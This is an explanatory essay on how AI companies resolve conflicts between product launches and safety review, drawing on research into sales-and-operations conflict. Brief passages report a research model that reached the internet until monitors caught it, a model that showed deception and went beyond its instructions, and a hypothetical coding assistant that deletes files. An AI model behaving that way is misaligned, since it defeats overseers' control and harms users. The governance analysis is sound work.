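# How AI companies settle conflicts between product launches and safety review

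## What do product teams and safety teams in an AI company have to agree on?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has to decide when to release one, to whom, and with what protections. Two groups of employees take part in that decision. The commercial function consists of teams, such as product, sales and growth, whose success depends on launches, users and revenue. The safety function consists of teams that test models for harm, judge whether the protections work, and advise on whether and how to release.

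Product and safety teams have to agree on which version of the model is the release candidate, how much testing is enough, how much risk the company can accept once its safeguards are in place, and the release date. Outsiders mostly see the date, but it depends on the other three decisions. A company that sets the date first has already partly decided how much testing to do.

The process leads up to a go/no-go decision, in which someone chooses to release the model, release it with conditions, delay it or cancel it. By then the company has made several smaller decisions of the same kind.

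### From the training run to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (release to outside users). Any company that trains a model, uses it in-house and then sells it goes through the same stages. At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, or limiting who can use it.

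Product and safety teams first have to agree, while a model is still in training, whether to continue, add protections first, or stop. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally that documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear engineering. OpenAI treats this as a goal and does not claim to have reached it. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. A configuration error had let a research model reach the internet to a limited extent, and OpenAI's monitors had caught it. The model is not yet on sale at this stage, but a pause can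 delay everything that follows. These early decisions matter more than they used to. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself.

The next decision is whether employees may use the model. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems. The people who want approval may well be the company's own engineers and researchers, who would work faster with a better model, so product and safety roles are harder to separate here than at a public launch.

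Product and safety teams have to agree on how long testing should take. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum. Staff could use a new version of a model only for safety testing until a set number of days after the company had filed a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety. The teams would no longer have to negotiate the minimum, but they would still have to agree on what to do if the wait ends and the testers have found a problem they cannot explain.

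Testing for public release is the most elaborate step. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated evaluations, which the company runs on every model the rules cover, and "deep dives", which can include attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies. Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a deep dive.

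The safeguards OpenAI needs depend on which threshold a model has crossed. At the "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, and the 2025 text required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. This became a practical matter on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards.

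A second document, the Safeguards Report, then describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. Its recommendation goes to the company's leaders, who make the final decision.

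Even after the fact, it can be hard to tell whether a company has delayed a model or cancelled it. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reported that the company had scrapped the release ahead of a planned October debut. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers pay for, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Ray adds that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. The product and safety teams therefore had to consider persistence as both a benefit and a risk.

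When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the known limits and the safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that adoption of such documents is uneven, and noted that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

A model may also need another safety review after release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, adding a significant new feature or letting customers retrain the model can trigger one if the earlier reports no longer apply. A change that a product team considers minor may therefore require a new review.

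### Rules made in advance, and what they leave open

These steps are based on safety frameworks, in which companies publish rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what must be in place before release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early official description of these frameworks, asked companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations, and internal accountability among the elements that companies' policies share. Such rules are appealing because people agree to them before anyone knows whose launch they will delay.

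Most of what product and safety teams still have to settle concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place and that someone must accept or refuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, bars release when residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, unless further measures bring it down. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail.

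Which harms count as severe depends on the document. The *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Under both, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on "holistic judgment", though OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule that out.

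Ziosi and colleagues borrow a distinction from general risk management between risk analysis and risk evaluation. Risk analysis estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk evaluation, which here does not mean testing the model, asks whether the company should accept a risk of that size. Testers have the expertise for the analysis, and a product manager should not be able to get a lower estimate by asking for one. Accepting a risk depends partly on what the product is worth, so the commercial team can fairly expect a say in that decision. When a meeting mixes up the two questions, people may be tempted to shade the estimate to win the argument about acceptance.

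The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### What each side knows, and why neither can manage alone

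The commercial team knows who will use the model and for what, what the company has told customers, and what a week's delay would cost. It also knows which features it could drop without ruining the launch. This information is easy to overlook, but a safety team needs it to propose a limited release instead of a delay.

The safety team knows what the model did in testing, how hard the testers pushed it, and which results they would not rely on, but a summary leaves out most of this. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. A clean result after three rushed days is therefore much weaker evidence than one after a month, even though the two can look identical on a slide.

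Each side also depends on the other. The product team can't launch without the safety team's sign-off, and the safety team needs time, computing power and access to the model before the launch date is fixed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing load from safety monitoring at 20 percent during development. To measure what a determined attacker could extract, testers need a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and the company may have to build that version separately. OpenAI says it starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding. Starting that early is possible only if someone has told the safety team what is coming.

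OpenAI's rules also reflect how product and safety teams depend on each other. The company asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI acknowledges that stronger evidence requirements slow releases but says they give it more confidence to proceed.

### Decision forums, and two ways a dispute can end

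The place where these claims meet is a decision forum, a standing meeting or committee that makes or advises on a release decision. Five features define it:

- Members: who has a seat, whom they report to, and whether both functions are in the room.
- Evidence: what members must see before they decide, and who prepares it. A committee that reads the launch team's summary is a different body from one that reads the test results.
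- Decision rule: whether members vote, need consensus, hold vetoes, or merely advise one person who decides.
- Timing: how long before the launch the forum meets, and whether anyone has already promised customers a date.
- Route of appeal: where a member who loses can take the matter. Passing a dispute to someone with authority over both sides is called escalation.

A conflict is resolved when the objection changes the decision or someone answers it with reasons and evidence, so a forum can reach a decision at every meeting and still handle disagreement badly. Suppose a tester asks for a two-week delay because a new coding assistant occasionally deletes files it should leave alone. The product lead offers to launch on time with deletion switched off. The tester reruns the trials and finds no further losses, and the forum records the finding and the fix. The conflict is resolved because the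 objection changed what the company launched, even though the launch date stayed the same.

A conflict is suppressed when people stop raising an objection even though nobody has fixed the problem or answered the objection. This would happen if the same tester reported the same deleted files, but the chair remarked that the announcement was already with the press and the meeting moved on. The tester would not bring it up again, and the minutes would list no open concerns. A committee can also suppress a conflict in favor of caution, by repeatedly delaying a model without ever answering a product manager's evidence that the safeguards work.

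Manufacturers have long faced a similar problem. In sales and operations planning, a company's departments agree, usually every month, on one plan for demand and supply. Sales staff forecast what customers will buy, operations staff estimate what the factories can make, and managers reconcile the two before the company commits to a plan. The comparison is useful because in both cases one department gains from an early promise that another has to keep, and because management researchers have studied how such departments reach agreement or fail to.

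AI companies have been much harder to study. Most of what outsiders know about their release forums comes from company documents, court testimony, leaks and former staff. Company documents describe how a process should run. Witnesses answer the questions lawyers ask, leakers choose what to leak, and people who left after a dispute remember it from one side. Even with regulation, outsiders still depend on companies' own accounts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say.

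Outside testers have also had limited access, mostly examining models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by the research organization GovAI. But the risks also depend on how companies use and govern the models internally. GovAI wants independent evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees to systems, staff and documents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their brief covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, which provide the evidence a release forum uses, but it doesn't cover the forum's discussions.

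## Why does conflict between sales and operations persist, and does the same hold for product and safety?

Sales and operations departments have long been known for quarreling. Since the 1960s, management researchers have attributed these conflicts mostly to how companies divide and reward work, and less to personality. If product and safety teams are in the same position, replacing a stubborn product lead or a pessimistic tester will not end their disputes.

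### What sets the two departments against each other

Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, gives the example of a production manager and a marketing manager. The production manager has to make certain goods within limits of quantity, quality, cost and time. The marketing manager has to sell them at a profit and keep customers satisfied. Conflict can arise when the two have different goals, or rank the same goals differently, and also depend on each other. They may share a facility, one may have to wait for the other's output, or a rule may require both to agree. Each manager then does his own part as well as he can, but the company as a whole does somewhat worse, which Pondy called suboptimization.

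Walton and Dutton (1969) combined the research into a general model in *The Management of Interdepartmental Conflict*. Besides interdependence, they stressed rewards that depend on each department's separate results and ambiguity about who is responsible for what. If an order reaches a customer late and nobody can tell whether the cause was a bad forecast or a slow factory, each department has a reason to blame the other. Drawing on their work, Smith, a columnist for the pharmaceutical trade press, advised managers to give departments compatible goals, make clear which one decides what, bring their status closer, and avoid arrangements in which work flows only one way.

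Barclay later tested several of these ideas on purchasing and engineering departments. Barriers to communication, the reward system and unclear responsibilities explained a substantial part of the variation in open conflict over buying decisions. The data came from informants in the departments, so conflict may cause some of these problems as well as result from them, since people who are already fighting tend to stop talking.

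Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch explained in 1967 why departments grow apart. Each department adapts to the part of the world it deals with. Salespeople with impatient customers learn to think in weeks and look after relationships, while engineers planning a new production line think in years and care more about getting the task right. The departments come to differ in their goals, time horizons and working styles, and each is good at its job partly because of those differences. Goh and Eldridge, in *Sales and Operations Planning*, quote the conclusion that "the greater the internal differences, the greater the need for coordination between units." They add that organizations of specialists may put more effort into dividing up a task than into putting the pieces back together.

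In 1977 Benson Shapiro listed eight areas of conflict between marketing and manufacturing, and Sousa, in *The Interface Between Marketing and Manufacturing*, found that later researchers largely accepted the list. The departments disagree about how much factory capacity to build, how often to change the production schedule, and how much stock to hold. Marketing wants a broad product range and a steady supply of new products, but every addition makes the factory more expensive and harder to run. The factory may judge quality by measures that customers do not care about. When costs are high, marketing blames the factory, and the factory blames marketing's demands for variety, quality and speed. They also disagree about installation and repair, which factory staff see as the last step of production and marketers see as customer service.

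Shapiro attributed much of this conflict to rewards. Companies judge marketers on sales, market share and new markets, and factory managers on running a smooth operation at low cost, so each side can do what it is rewarded for and still hurt the other's results. Different careers widen the gap, because marketers had usually come up through sales while many factory managers had started as foremen, and each group understood its own problems best. Sousa also cites a study of the can and tube industry in which people thought their counterparts held different values and blamed them for poor communication.

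### One forecast, two answers

A hypothetical stocking problem shows how far two honest departments can disagree even when they accept the same forecast. A company has to decide how many units of a seasonal product to make before it knows the demand. The forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 200, so demand has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 800 and 1,200. Each sale missed because the product has run out costs the company 40, and each unit left over at the end of the season costs it 20.

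The company can find the best stock by comparing the expected saving from one more unit with the expected waste. An extra unit saves 40 if demand is high enough to use it and wastes 20 if not. If F is the probability that the planned stock will cover demand, the expected saving is 40 × (1 − F) and the expected waste is 20 × F. The company should keep adding units until the two are equal, which happens when F = 40/(40 + 20), or two-thirds. With this forecast, that takes a stock of about 1,086 units.

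Now suppose the company charges the sales department the full 40 for a lost sale but only 2 for a leftover unit, because another budget covers the warehouse. By the same calculation, sales wants to cover demand with a probability of 40/42, about 95 percent, and asks for 1,334 units. Operations pays the full 20 for a leftover unit but only 5 for a lost sale, so it aims for a probability of 5/25, or 20 percent, and asks for 832 units.

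| | Operations' choice | Best for the company | Sales' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in stock | 832 | 1,086 | 1,334 |
| Chance of covering demand | 20% | 67% | 95% |
| Average leftover units | 22 | 130 | 338 |
| Average lost sales | 191 | 44 | 4 |
| Average cost to the company | 8,070 | 4,360 | 6,910 |
| Average charge to operations | 1,400 | 2,820 | 6,770 |
| Average charge to sales | 7,670 | 2,020 | 830 |

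The departments are about 500 units apart, although they agree completely about demand. The gap is proportional to the standard deviation, so halving the uncertainty would reduce it to about 250 units, but only a perfect forecast would close it. Neither department offers to compromise because, as the last two rows of the table show, the company's best choice doubles the charge to operations and more than doubles the charge to sales. A manager who gave way for the good of the company would therefore look worse at the end of the year.

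Splitting the difference happens to work well here. The midpoint of the two requests is 1,083 units, which is almost exactly right, but it could be far off with other charges. The method also rewards exaggeration. If operations knows that the boss always splits the difference, it can ask for 600 units instead of 832. The midpoint then drops to 967, which lowers the charge to operations but raises the company's average cost to about 5,180.

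The obvious fix is to charge both departments the company's true costs, so that both would ask for 1,086 units. But the true costs are hard to determine. Nobody records the customers who leave because a shelf is empty, so the figure of 40 is partly a guess, and salespeople will object to paying for leftovers caused by a late delivery. *On Manufacturing/Marketing Incentives* works out a plan for self-interested managers. The owner pays the manufacturing manager a fixed rate for all the capacity he delivers, each marketing manager keeps all the returns from her own product, and every manager pays the owner a fixed fee. Even under this plan, the marketing managers often complain about the stock levels, which the owner announces in advance. The owner can end the complaints without any loss by letting the marketing managers set the levels.

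But better incentives may not be essential. *Cross-functional alignment in supply chain planning* (Oliva and Watson, 2011) describes a company whose planning process aligned its departments even though their incentives did not.

### Why companies live with the conflict

Some theorists of the 1950s and 1960s expected conflict to correct itself, because people who notice it will try to end it. The sociologist Harrison White thought this naive, since he had watched managers carry on intense conflicts without a break. Pondy argued that people may dislike a dispute and try to end it, but if they fail, they will stay at the company as long as their pay and prospects make up for it, so the conflict can last for years.

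The way sales and operations handle one conflict makes the next harder to resolve. Departments that see themselves as opponents often bargain when they could be solving a problem together. Pondy, citing Walton, Dutton and their colleague H. G. Fitch, describes how each side rations its information, deliberately distorts some of it, keeps its dealings formal and grows suspicious of the other. The request for 600 units in the stocking example is one such distortion. Once the salespeople discover it, they will doubt the next figure from operations too, even if it is honest. Pondy added that parties to a traditionally hostile relationship, such as sales and production, may see conflict where there is none.

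Managers often respond by asking the two sides to talk more. That works when each has misunderstood what the other wants. But Pondy warned that when their positions are opposed, more open communication may only make things worse. Sales and operations in the example have no misunderstanding to clear up, since each already knows the other's reasoning.

A company may also tolerate open conflict because it learns from it. *Overt Interfunctional Conflict (and its Reduction Through Business Strategy)* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1995) models a production department that wants long runs of the same product and a sales department that wants a broad range. Each presents arguments that damage the other's position. Those arguments contain information, such as the cost of making an extra color, that an executive might not get from a department arguing only for itself. The departments can still fight more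 than is good for profits, and one remedy in the model is to concentrate innovative talent in a single department.

An AI company that followed this advice by putting its best researchers into product work would probably have calmer release meetings, but it would also know less about what its models can do wrong. A lack of conflict between the teams is therefore poor evidence of a healthy process unless someone also checks how much each team is still learning.

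*When Not All Conflict Is Bad* also questions the common view that harmony between marketing and manufacturing improves performance. It models two competing companies. In each, a manufacturing manager who tries to cut costs and a marketing manager who tries to raise revenue bargain over price and quality.

In 1967 Pondy treated conflict as a disturbance in an otherwise cooperative organization, according to Coleman, Redding and colleagues in *Systemic-Level Influences on Organizational Conflict Processes*. By 1992 he saw organizations as systems that keep conflict going, and wanted managers to arrange "the right conflict episodes, with the right conflicting parties, over the right issues." At an AI company, the right issues would plausibly include whether a test result is reliable, but not whether the tester is a team player.

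### Where product and safety teams are in the same position

Product and safety teams depend on each other in all the ways Pondy described. Their work mostly flows one way, from the people who build the model to the people who check it, and Smith advised managers to avoid that arrangement.

Product and safety staff are rewarded differently, much as sales and operations staff are. A product manager feels most of the effects of a delay at once, in missed targets and annoyed customers, but may be working on something else if a harm appears a year later. A tester who misses a serious danger can expect blame, but gets little credit for a launch that goes well. The two can therefore trust the same test results equally and still want launch dates a month apart, just as the two departments in the stocking example want different amounts of stock because of their different rewards. It is hard to judge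 how strong this effect is inside AI companies, because outsiders rarely see how they set bonuses. Many employees also hold shares, which would give a tester some stake in the launch and a product manager some stake in avoiding a scandal.

Each side also has information that the other cannot easily check. A product manager can overstate what a week's delay would cost. A testing lead who expects her request to be cut in half can ask for four weeks when she needs two. If leaders learn to discount such requests, they will also cut honest ones, and a team that needs four weeks for testing will get only two.

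Pondy observed that in bargaining between groups, the sense of conflict grows as the deadline approaches. A launch date sets such a deadline for product and safety teams. An objection that would have been a technical question months before launch becomes an obstacle in the final week, even if the evidence behind it is the same.

Some differences may also remain however rewards are changed. O'Leary and Ryan (1969), in *A Study of Conflict Resolution in Criminal Justice*, questioned 31 police and probation officials who deal with the same offenders. One question was whether correctional policy should rely more on community treatment and less on prison. On a scale from −3 to +3, the probation officials averaged +2.81 and the police −0.07. The two groups were close, at +2.75 and +2.23, on whether it is sometimes fair to let people off probation early. The sample was small, and the study did not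 look at businesses. But people choose safety work or product work partly because of what they believe, and some of those beliefs will probably stay the same when a company changes its bonus plan. O'Leary and Ryan also noted that when police and probation agencies met to discuss their differences, they usually reached an uneasy compromise that glossed over the real problems, which then came back.

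### Where the comparison fails

Sales and operations can both state their case in money, so an executive who trusts neither can still choose the option with the lowest cost in the table. A product manager can put a price on a two-week delay, but a tester who believes that a model would give a would-be poisoner slightly more help cannot honestly convert that into dollars. The thresholds in safety frameworks help somewhat, but people still have to judge the residual risk without a market price. This puts the safety team at a disadvantage in a busy meeting. Pondy found that organizations with more conflicts than they have time for concentrate on those with quick, routine solutions, and a risk that nobody can measure is easy to put off.

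Feedback on safety testing is also much weaker. A company that overstocks in June can see the leftovers in September and correct its forecast. Suppose that one AI release in fifty contains a flaw that will cause a disaster, and that an extra round of testing catches half of these flaws. A company that always skips the extra testing has an 82 percent chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster, compared with 90 percent for a company that always does it. Nobody could tell from ten releases without a disaster which company had been careful. Meanwhile, 99 of every 100 extra rounds of testing would find nothing, so the safety team would almost always seem to have wasted everyone's time, even if the testing was well worth doing.

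Other AI failures show up quickly. If a coding assistant deletes files, customers will complain within days, and product and safety teams can learn from the complaints much as a factory learns from returned goods. The comparison with sales and operations holds best for these frequent, visible faults and is weakest for the severe harms that safety frameworks mainly address.

A company can sell leftover stock at a discount, and a customer who found the shelf empty may come back next week. Some of the harm from an AI model, however, is permanent. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already used it for, and it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. Launching an unsafe model is therefore harder to correct than delaying a safe one, because a company that waits can still launch next month.

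Pondy suggested that departments could use buffers to depend less on each other. With enough goods in the warehouse, sales and production do not have to coordinate perfectly. A stock of tested models would not help AI companies much, since customers want the new one. The closest equivalents are a few spare weeks added to the schedule before anyone announces a launch date, and an initial release to a small group of users. Both delay the full launch, which is a serious disadvantage when rivals are launching every few months.

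The balance of power is different too. Sousa cites research in which marketing managers felt more dependent on manufacturing than manufacturing managers felt on them, which makes sense because marketing has nothing to sell unless the factory makes the goods. A safety team has no such hold over the product team. By the time of the final review, the model already works, and only a rule requiring the review stands in the way of a launch. Executives can quickly overrule the reviewers, but they can't make a factory produce goods without parts. The safety team also depends on the product team for the revenue that pays for its computers and salaries.

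### When the harm falls on outsiders

In the stocking example, the company pays for both kinds of mistake, so the best choice for the company is also a reasonable way to settle the dispute. But an unsafe release can injure people who do not work for the company, own its shares or use its products, so even a perfectly informed and fair-minded committee may reach the wrong decision. Another example with invented numbers illustrates this.

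Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that would do 10 billion dollars of harm. Delaying the launch for more testing would cost the company 30 million dollars and have a 50 percent chance of catching the flaw if it exists. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 billion, or 100 million dollars, so for society as a whole the delay is worth more than three times what it costs.

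But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lost customers, fines and damages, the delay would save it an expected 10 million dollars and still cost it 30 million. A forum that served the company's interest perfectly would choose to launch, even if nobody in the meeting hid a test result, misjudged a probability or silenced a colleague.

With the same numbers, the delay benefits society if the chance of the flaw is above 0.6 percent, but it benefits the company only if the chance is above 6 percent. Between those figures, better testing and a more open discussion would not remove the conflict, because the company would still do better to launch on time and society would still do better with the delay.

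The figure for society leaves out the benefits users lose while they wait. If those were worth 80 million dollars, the full cost of the delay would be 110 million, and launching would be better for society as a whole. A delay also prevents less harm if customers switch to a rival's model with the same flaw. A product manager who raises these points is making a serious argument about the public interest.

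A company's share of the harm can rise above the tenth assumed in the example. If it causes a disaster, its damaged reputation may lose it customers who were never in danger themselves, and courts may hold it liable to the victims. With the example's numbers, the delay becomes worthwhile for the company once it bears 30 percent of the harm. But reputation and liability both depend on someone tracing the harm to the model, which may be difficult when a criminal used several tools. Liability is also less effective for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

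A company can also decide to care about harm it will never have to pay for. Several AI developers say their mission is to benefit humanity, and a company that takes this seriously will give some weight to outsiders' losses. In the example, that weight does not have to be large. The company bears 10 million dollars of the expected harm and outsiders bear 90 million, so it would wait if it valued each dollar of their losses at about 22 cents or more.

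## How does sales and operations planning settle disputes, and does it work?

Sales and operations planning (S&OP) lets departments keep their different goals but makes them argue out their differences on a schedule. The plan they agree on usually covers about the next 12 months. In a 2012 survey cited in *Sales and Operations Planning (S&OP)* (Ambrose and Rutherford, 2016), 70 percent of global manufacturers had adopted the process. To show how much balancing demand and supply badly can cost, Ambrose and Rutherford give the example of Cisco, which wrote off $2.1 billion of stock after the dot-com crash.

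### The monthly cycle

The cycle begins at the end of the month, when the planning team collects the latest figures and compares the company's results with its targets. People in the later meetings work from this record, so they shouldn't have to argue about what happened last month.

Sales staff then prepare a demand forecast. They talk to marketing about new products, advertising and promotions, and to finance because the company also needs the forecast expressed in money. The forecast must be "unconstrained", meaning it covers what customers would buy whether or not the factory can make it. Operations therefore has no grounds for cutting the forecast just because its machines are busy.

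Operations drafts a supply plan at the same time, including any stock it wants to build up or run down. The company combines the two plans into a rough-cut capacity plan, a first check on whether it can make what it expects to sell. Suppose a coffee machine maker forecasts sales of 1,300 machines in June because a retail chain is planning a promotion. It has 100 machines in stock and can make 1,000 on normal shifts, so it is 200 short.

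Mid-level managers take both plans to a pre-meeting with the process owner, who runs the planning process and may be the head of the supply chain. There the departments can bargain over their plans. Sales might move the promotion, or operations might add a shift. If the managers cannot agree, they work out alternative scenarios. For the coffee machines, one might be overtime at an extra cost of 6,000, and another might be a promotion in July, which would lose about 3,200 in profit and annoy the retail chain. Meanwhile, finance updates its plan to compare the company's performance with the budget.

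The executives meet last, again with the process owner. They decide what the managers could not, review the performance figures and adjust the business plan. In the example, they would have to judge how much the retail chain's goodwill is worth, which neither department can settle from its own figures. TechTarget's *What is sales and operations planning (S&OP)?* describes a broader role in which the executives review the whole plan and approve the final version. In that role, they can reopen points the managers have already agreed on.

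This order separates estimates from decisions, like the distinction between risk analysis and risk evaluation. Sales first estimates what customers want, and participants in the meetings then decide how much of that demand to meet. If sales lowered the forecast to match the factory's capacity, executives would not know how many sales they were giving up. Similarly, if testers adjusted a risk estimate to fit a launch date, an AI company's leaders would not know how much risk they were accepting.

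A company can also hold every meeting in the cycle on time and record no disputes without settling anything. According to Ambrose and Rutherford, when companies are new to the process, operations often simply accepts the sales forecast, and sales and marketing managers may stop attending meetings that seem pointless to them.

### A company that made it work

Oliva and Watson give an unusually detailed account of the process at a consumer electronics manufacturer, which they call the Leitax Corporation in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (2006). Their longer 2009 article under the same title examined the company's forecasting, and their 2011 article on cross-functional alignment looked at the planning process as a whole.

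The departments at Leitax had different incentives and blind spots, and both can bias a forecast. A sales manager who wants plenty of stock may forecast high on purpose, while a finance manager may forecast low only because nobody has told her about a new customer. *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, which describes a laboratory experiment on deliberate bias, also distinguishes intentional from unintentional errors. Better information corrects unintentional errors and makes intentional ones easier to spot, but it does not remove the motive for them.

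Leitax used consensus forecasting, in which departments work toward one forecast that all of them will use. Over time, the departments built a shared set of assumptions about price changes, the products on offer, promotion schedules, competitors' actions and general market conditions.

The INSEAD article *Making the crowd wiser* uses the Leitax study to illustrate a method for combining experts' judgments. The company first collects everything the experts know in a shared folder, then asks each for a forecast based only on that folder. It can then safely average the forecasts. Averaging works badly when the experts know different things. Suppose three managers all expect ordinary sales of 1,000 units, and each also knows of a different extra order for 100. Each forecasts 1,100, so the average is 1,100, but actual sales will be 1,300. If they had pooled what they knew, all three would have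 forecast 1,300. Similarly, three testers who have each found a different flaw in a model may each consider it nearly ready, and averaging their judgments can miss the combined effect of the three flaws.

Writing down assumptions also changes what people argue about. If sales forecasts 1,300 coffee machines and operations expects only 1,000, each can accuse the other of bias. Once sales splits its forecast into 1,000 ordinary sales and 300 from the promotion, they only have to discuss whether the promotion will go ahead and whether 300 is reasonable, given how the last one went. In such a meeting, operations would struggle to defend the exaggerated request for 600 units in the earlier stocking problem, because it would have to explain where the number came from.

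Oliva and Watson describe the Leitax meetings as constructive engagement. The departments checked the forecast and the plan by confronting each other over them. Team members came to expect each other to share information and discouraged anyone from holding it back. They still did not trust the other departments to give up their biases, so the process did not depend on that trust.

The 2011 article judges a planning process by three qualities. Information quality is how well the content and form of the information suit the decision. Procedural quality is how soundly the team reasons from that information to a plan. Alignment quality is whether the departments then act on the same plan. Oliva and Watson found evidence that alignment in carrying out the plan can matter more than the other two qualities. A company that plans for 1,200 coffee machines, makes 1,200 and promotes 1,200 will do fairly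 well even if it could have sold 1,300. It will do badly, even with a perfect forecast, if the factory quietly makes 900.

That finding is harder to apply to AI model releases, because having every team launch on the agreed day does not help if the model has a dangerous flaw.

Leitax achieved all this even though its formal incentives did not support cooperation. Oliva and Watson suggested that the lack of shared rewards may even have helped, because each department had to take part to protect its own interests. They also saw a benefit in keeping incentives different, because each department then stays focused on what its own stakeholders need. That argument has some force for AI companies, since a tester who earned a bonus when a model launched on time would have less reason to look for problems.

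All three articles are about the same company, where the process worked, so they cannot show how often a process overcomes incentives like these.

### What surveys of many companies found

Research on sales and operations planning was thin for a long time. *A coordination framework for sales and operations planning (S&OP)* (Tuomikangas and Kaipia, 2014) reviewed 99 articles published from 2001 to 2013. Practitioners wrote 75 of them and gave little or no detail on how they had reached their conclusions. Of the 24 academic articles, only seven were surveys or case studies, and each case study covered a single company.

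The articles also contained little about how companies settle disagreements. Nearly all discussed planning and data, but only 17 percent of the academic articles and 11 percent of the practitioners' articles covered how companies structure and centralize decisions. Informal communication, such as a phone call between two managers before the meeting, came up in 4 percent of the academic articles and 3 percent of the practitioners' articles.

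Ambrose and Rutherford describe a later, larger survey of 725 operations directors in several countries, which found that the process had a moderate to large positive effect on important aspects of manufacturing performance. A second analysis of that survey found a stronger link in companies with complex products and production processes. However, all the respondents came from operations, so the results leave out the views of sales departments.

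Ambrose and Rutherford surveyed 123 members of planning teams, 70 from sales and 53 from operations, at companies with a median revenue of $3 billion. They wanted to know which features of a team went with more collaboration, and whether more collaborative teams were also more effective.

They reported standardized coefficients. Joint rewards had a coefficient of 0.29 for collaboration, so if two teams were alike in the other respects, the one that scored a standard deviation higher on joint rewards would score 0.29 standard deviations higher on collaboration. Social cohesion, or how well the members got along, came next at 0.25, followed by clear procedures at 0.21 and good information at 0.17. Centralization, where the team had to refer even small matters to upper management, had a coefficient of −0.15. Collaboration in turn had a coefficient of 0.28 for effectiveness.

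Ambrose and Rutherford's coefficients show a slightly stronger overall link with effectiveness for clear procedures than for joint rewards, although the researchers call joint rewards the greatest overall driver. Adding each factor's direct link with effectiveness to its indirect link through collaboration gives about 0.25 for procedures and 0.22 for both information and joint rewards. With only 123 respondents, these differences are too small to mean much, and they are not a good reason for a company to reorganize its bonuses.

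They also argue that their results are evidence against Oliva and Watson's idea that a lack of joint rewards makes departments engage with each other. The two findings could both hold, because teams with joint rewards may collaborate more on average even if a company like Leitax manages well without them.

The measure of effectiveness is a more serious weakness. Respondents said whether the process had helped them understand other departments' challenges, made them feel professionally accomplished, made them willing to keep working together, and made them feel the team was successful. A team with pleasant meetings could score well on all four even if nobody raised an objection all year. In other kinds of groups, too much friendliness can lead people to agree too quickly. Ambrose and Rutherford think planning teams are safe from this because their departments have competing agendas, but they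 did not test for it.

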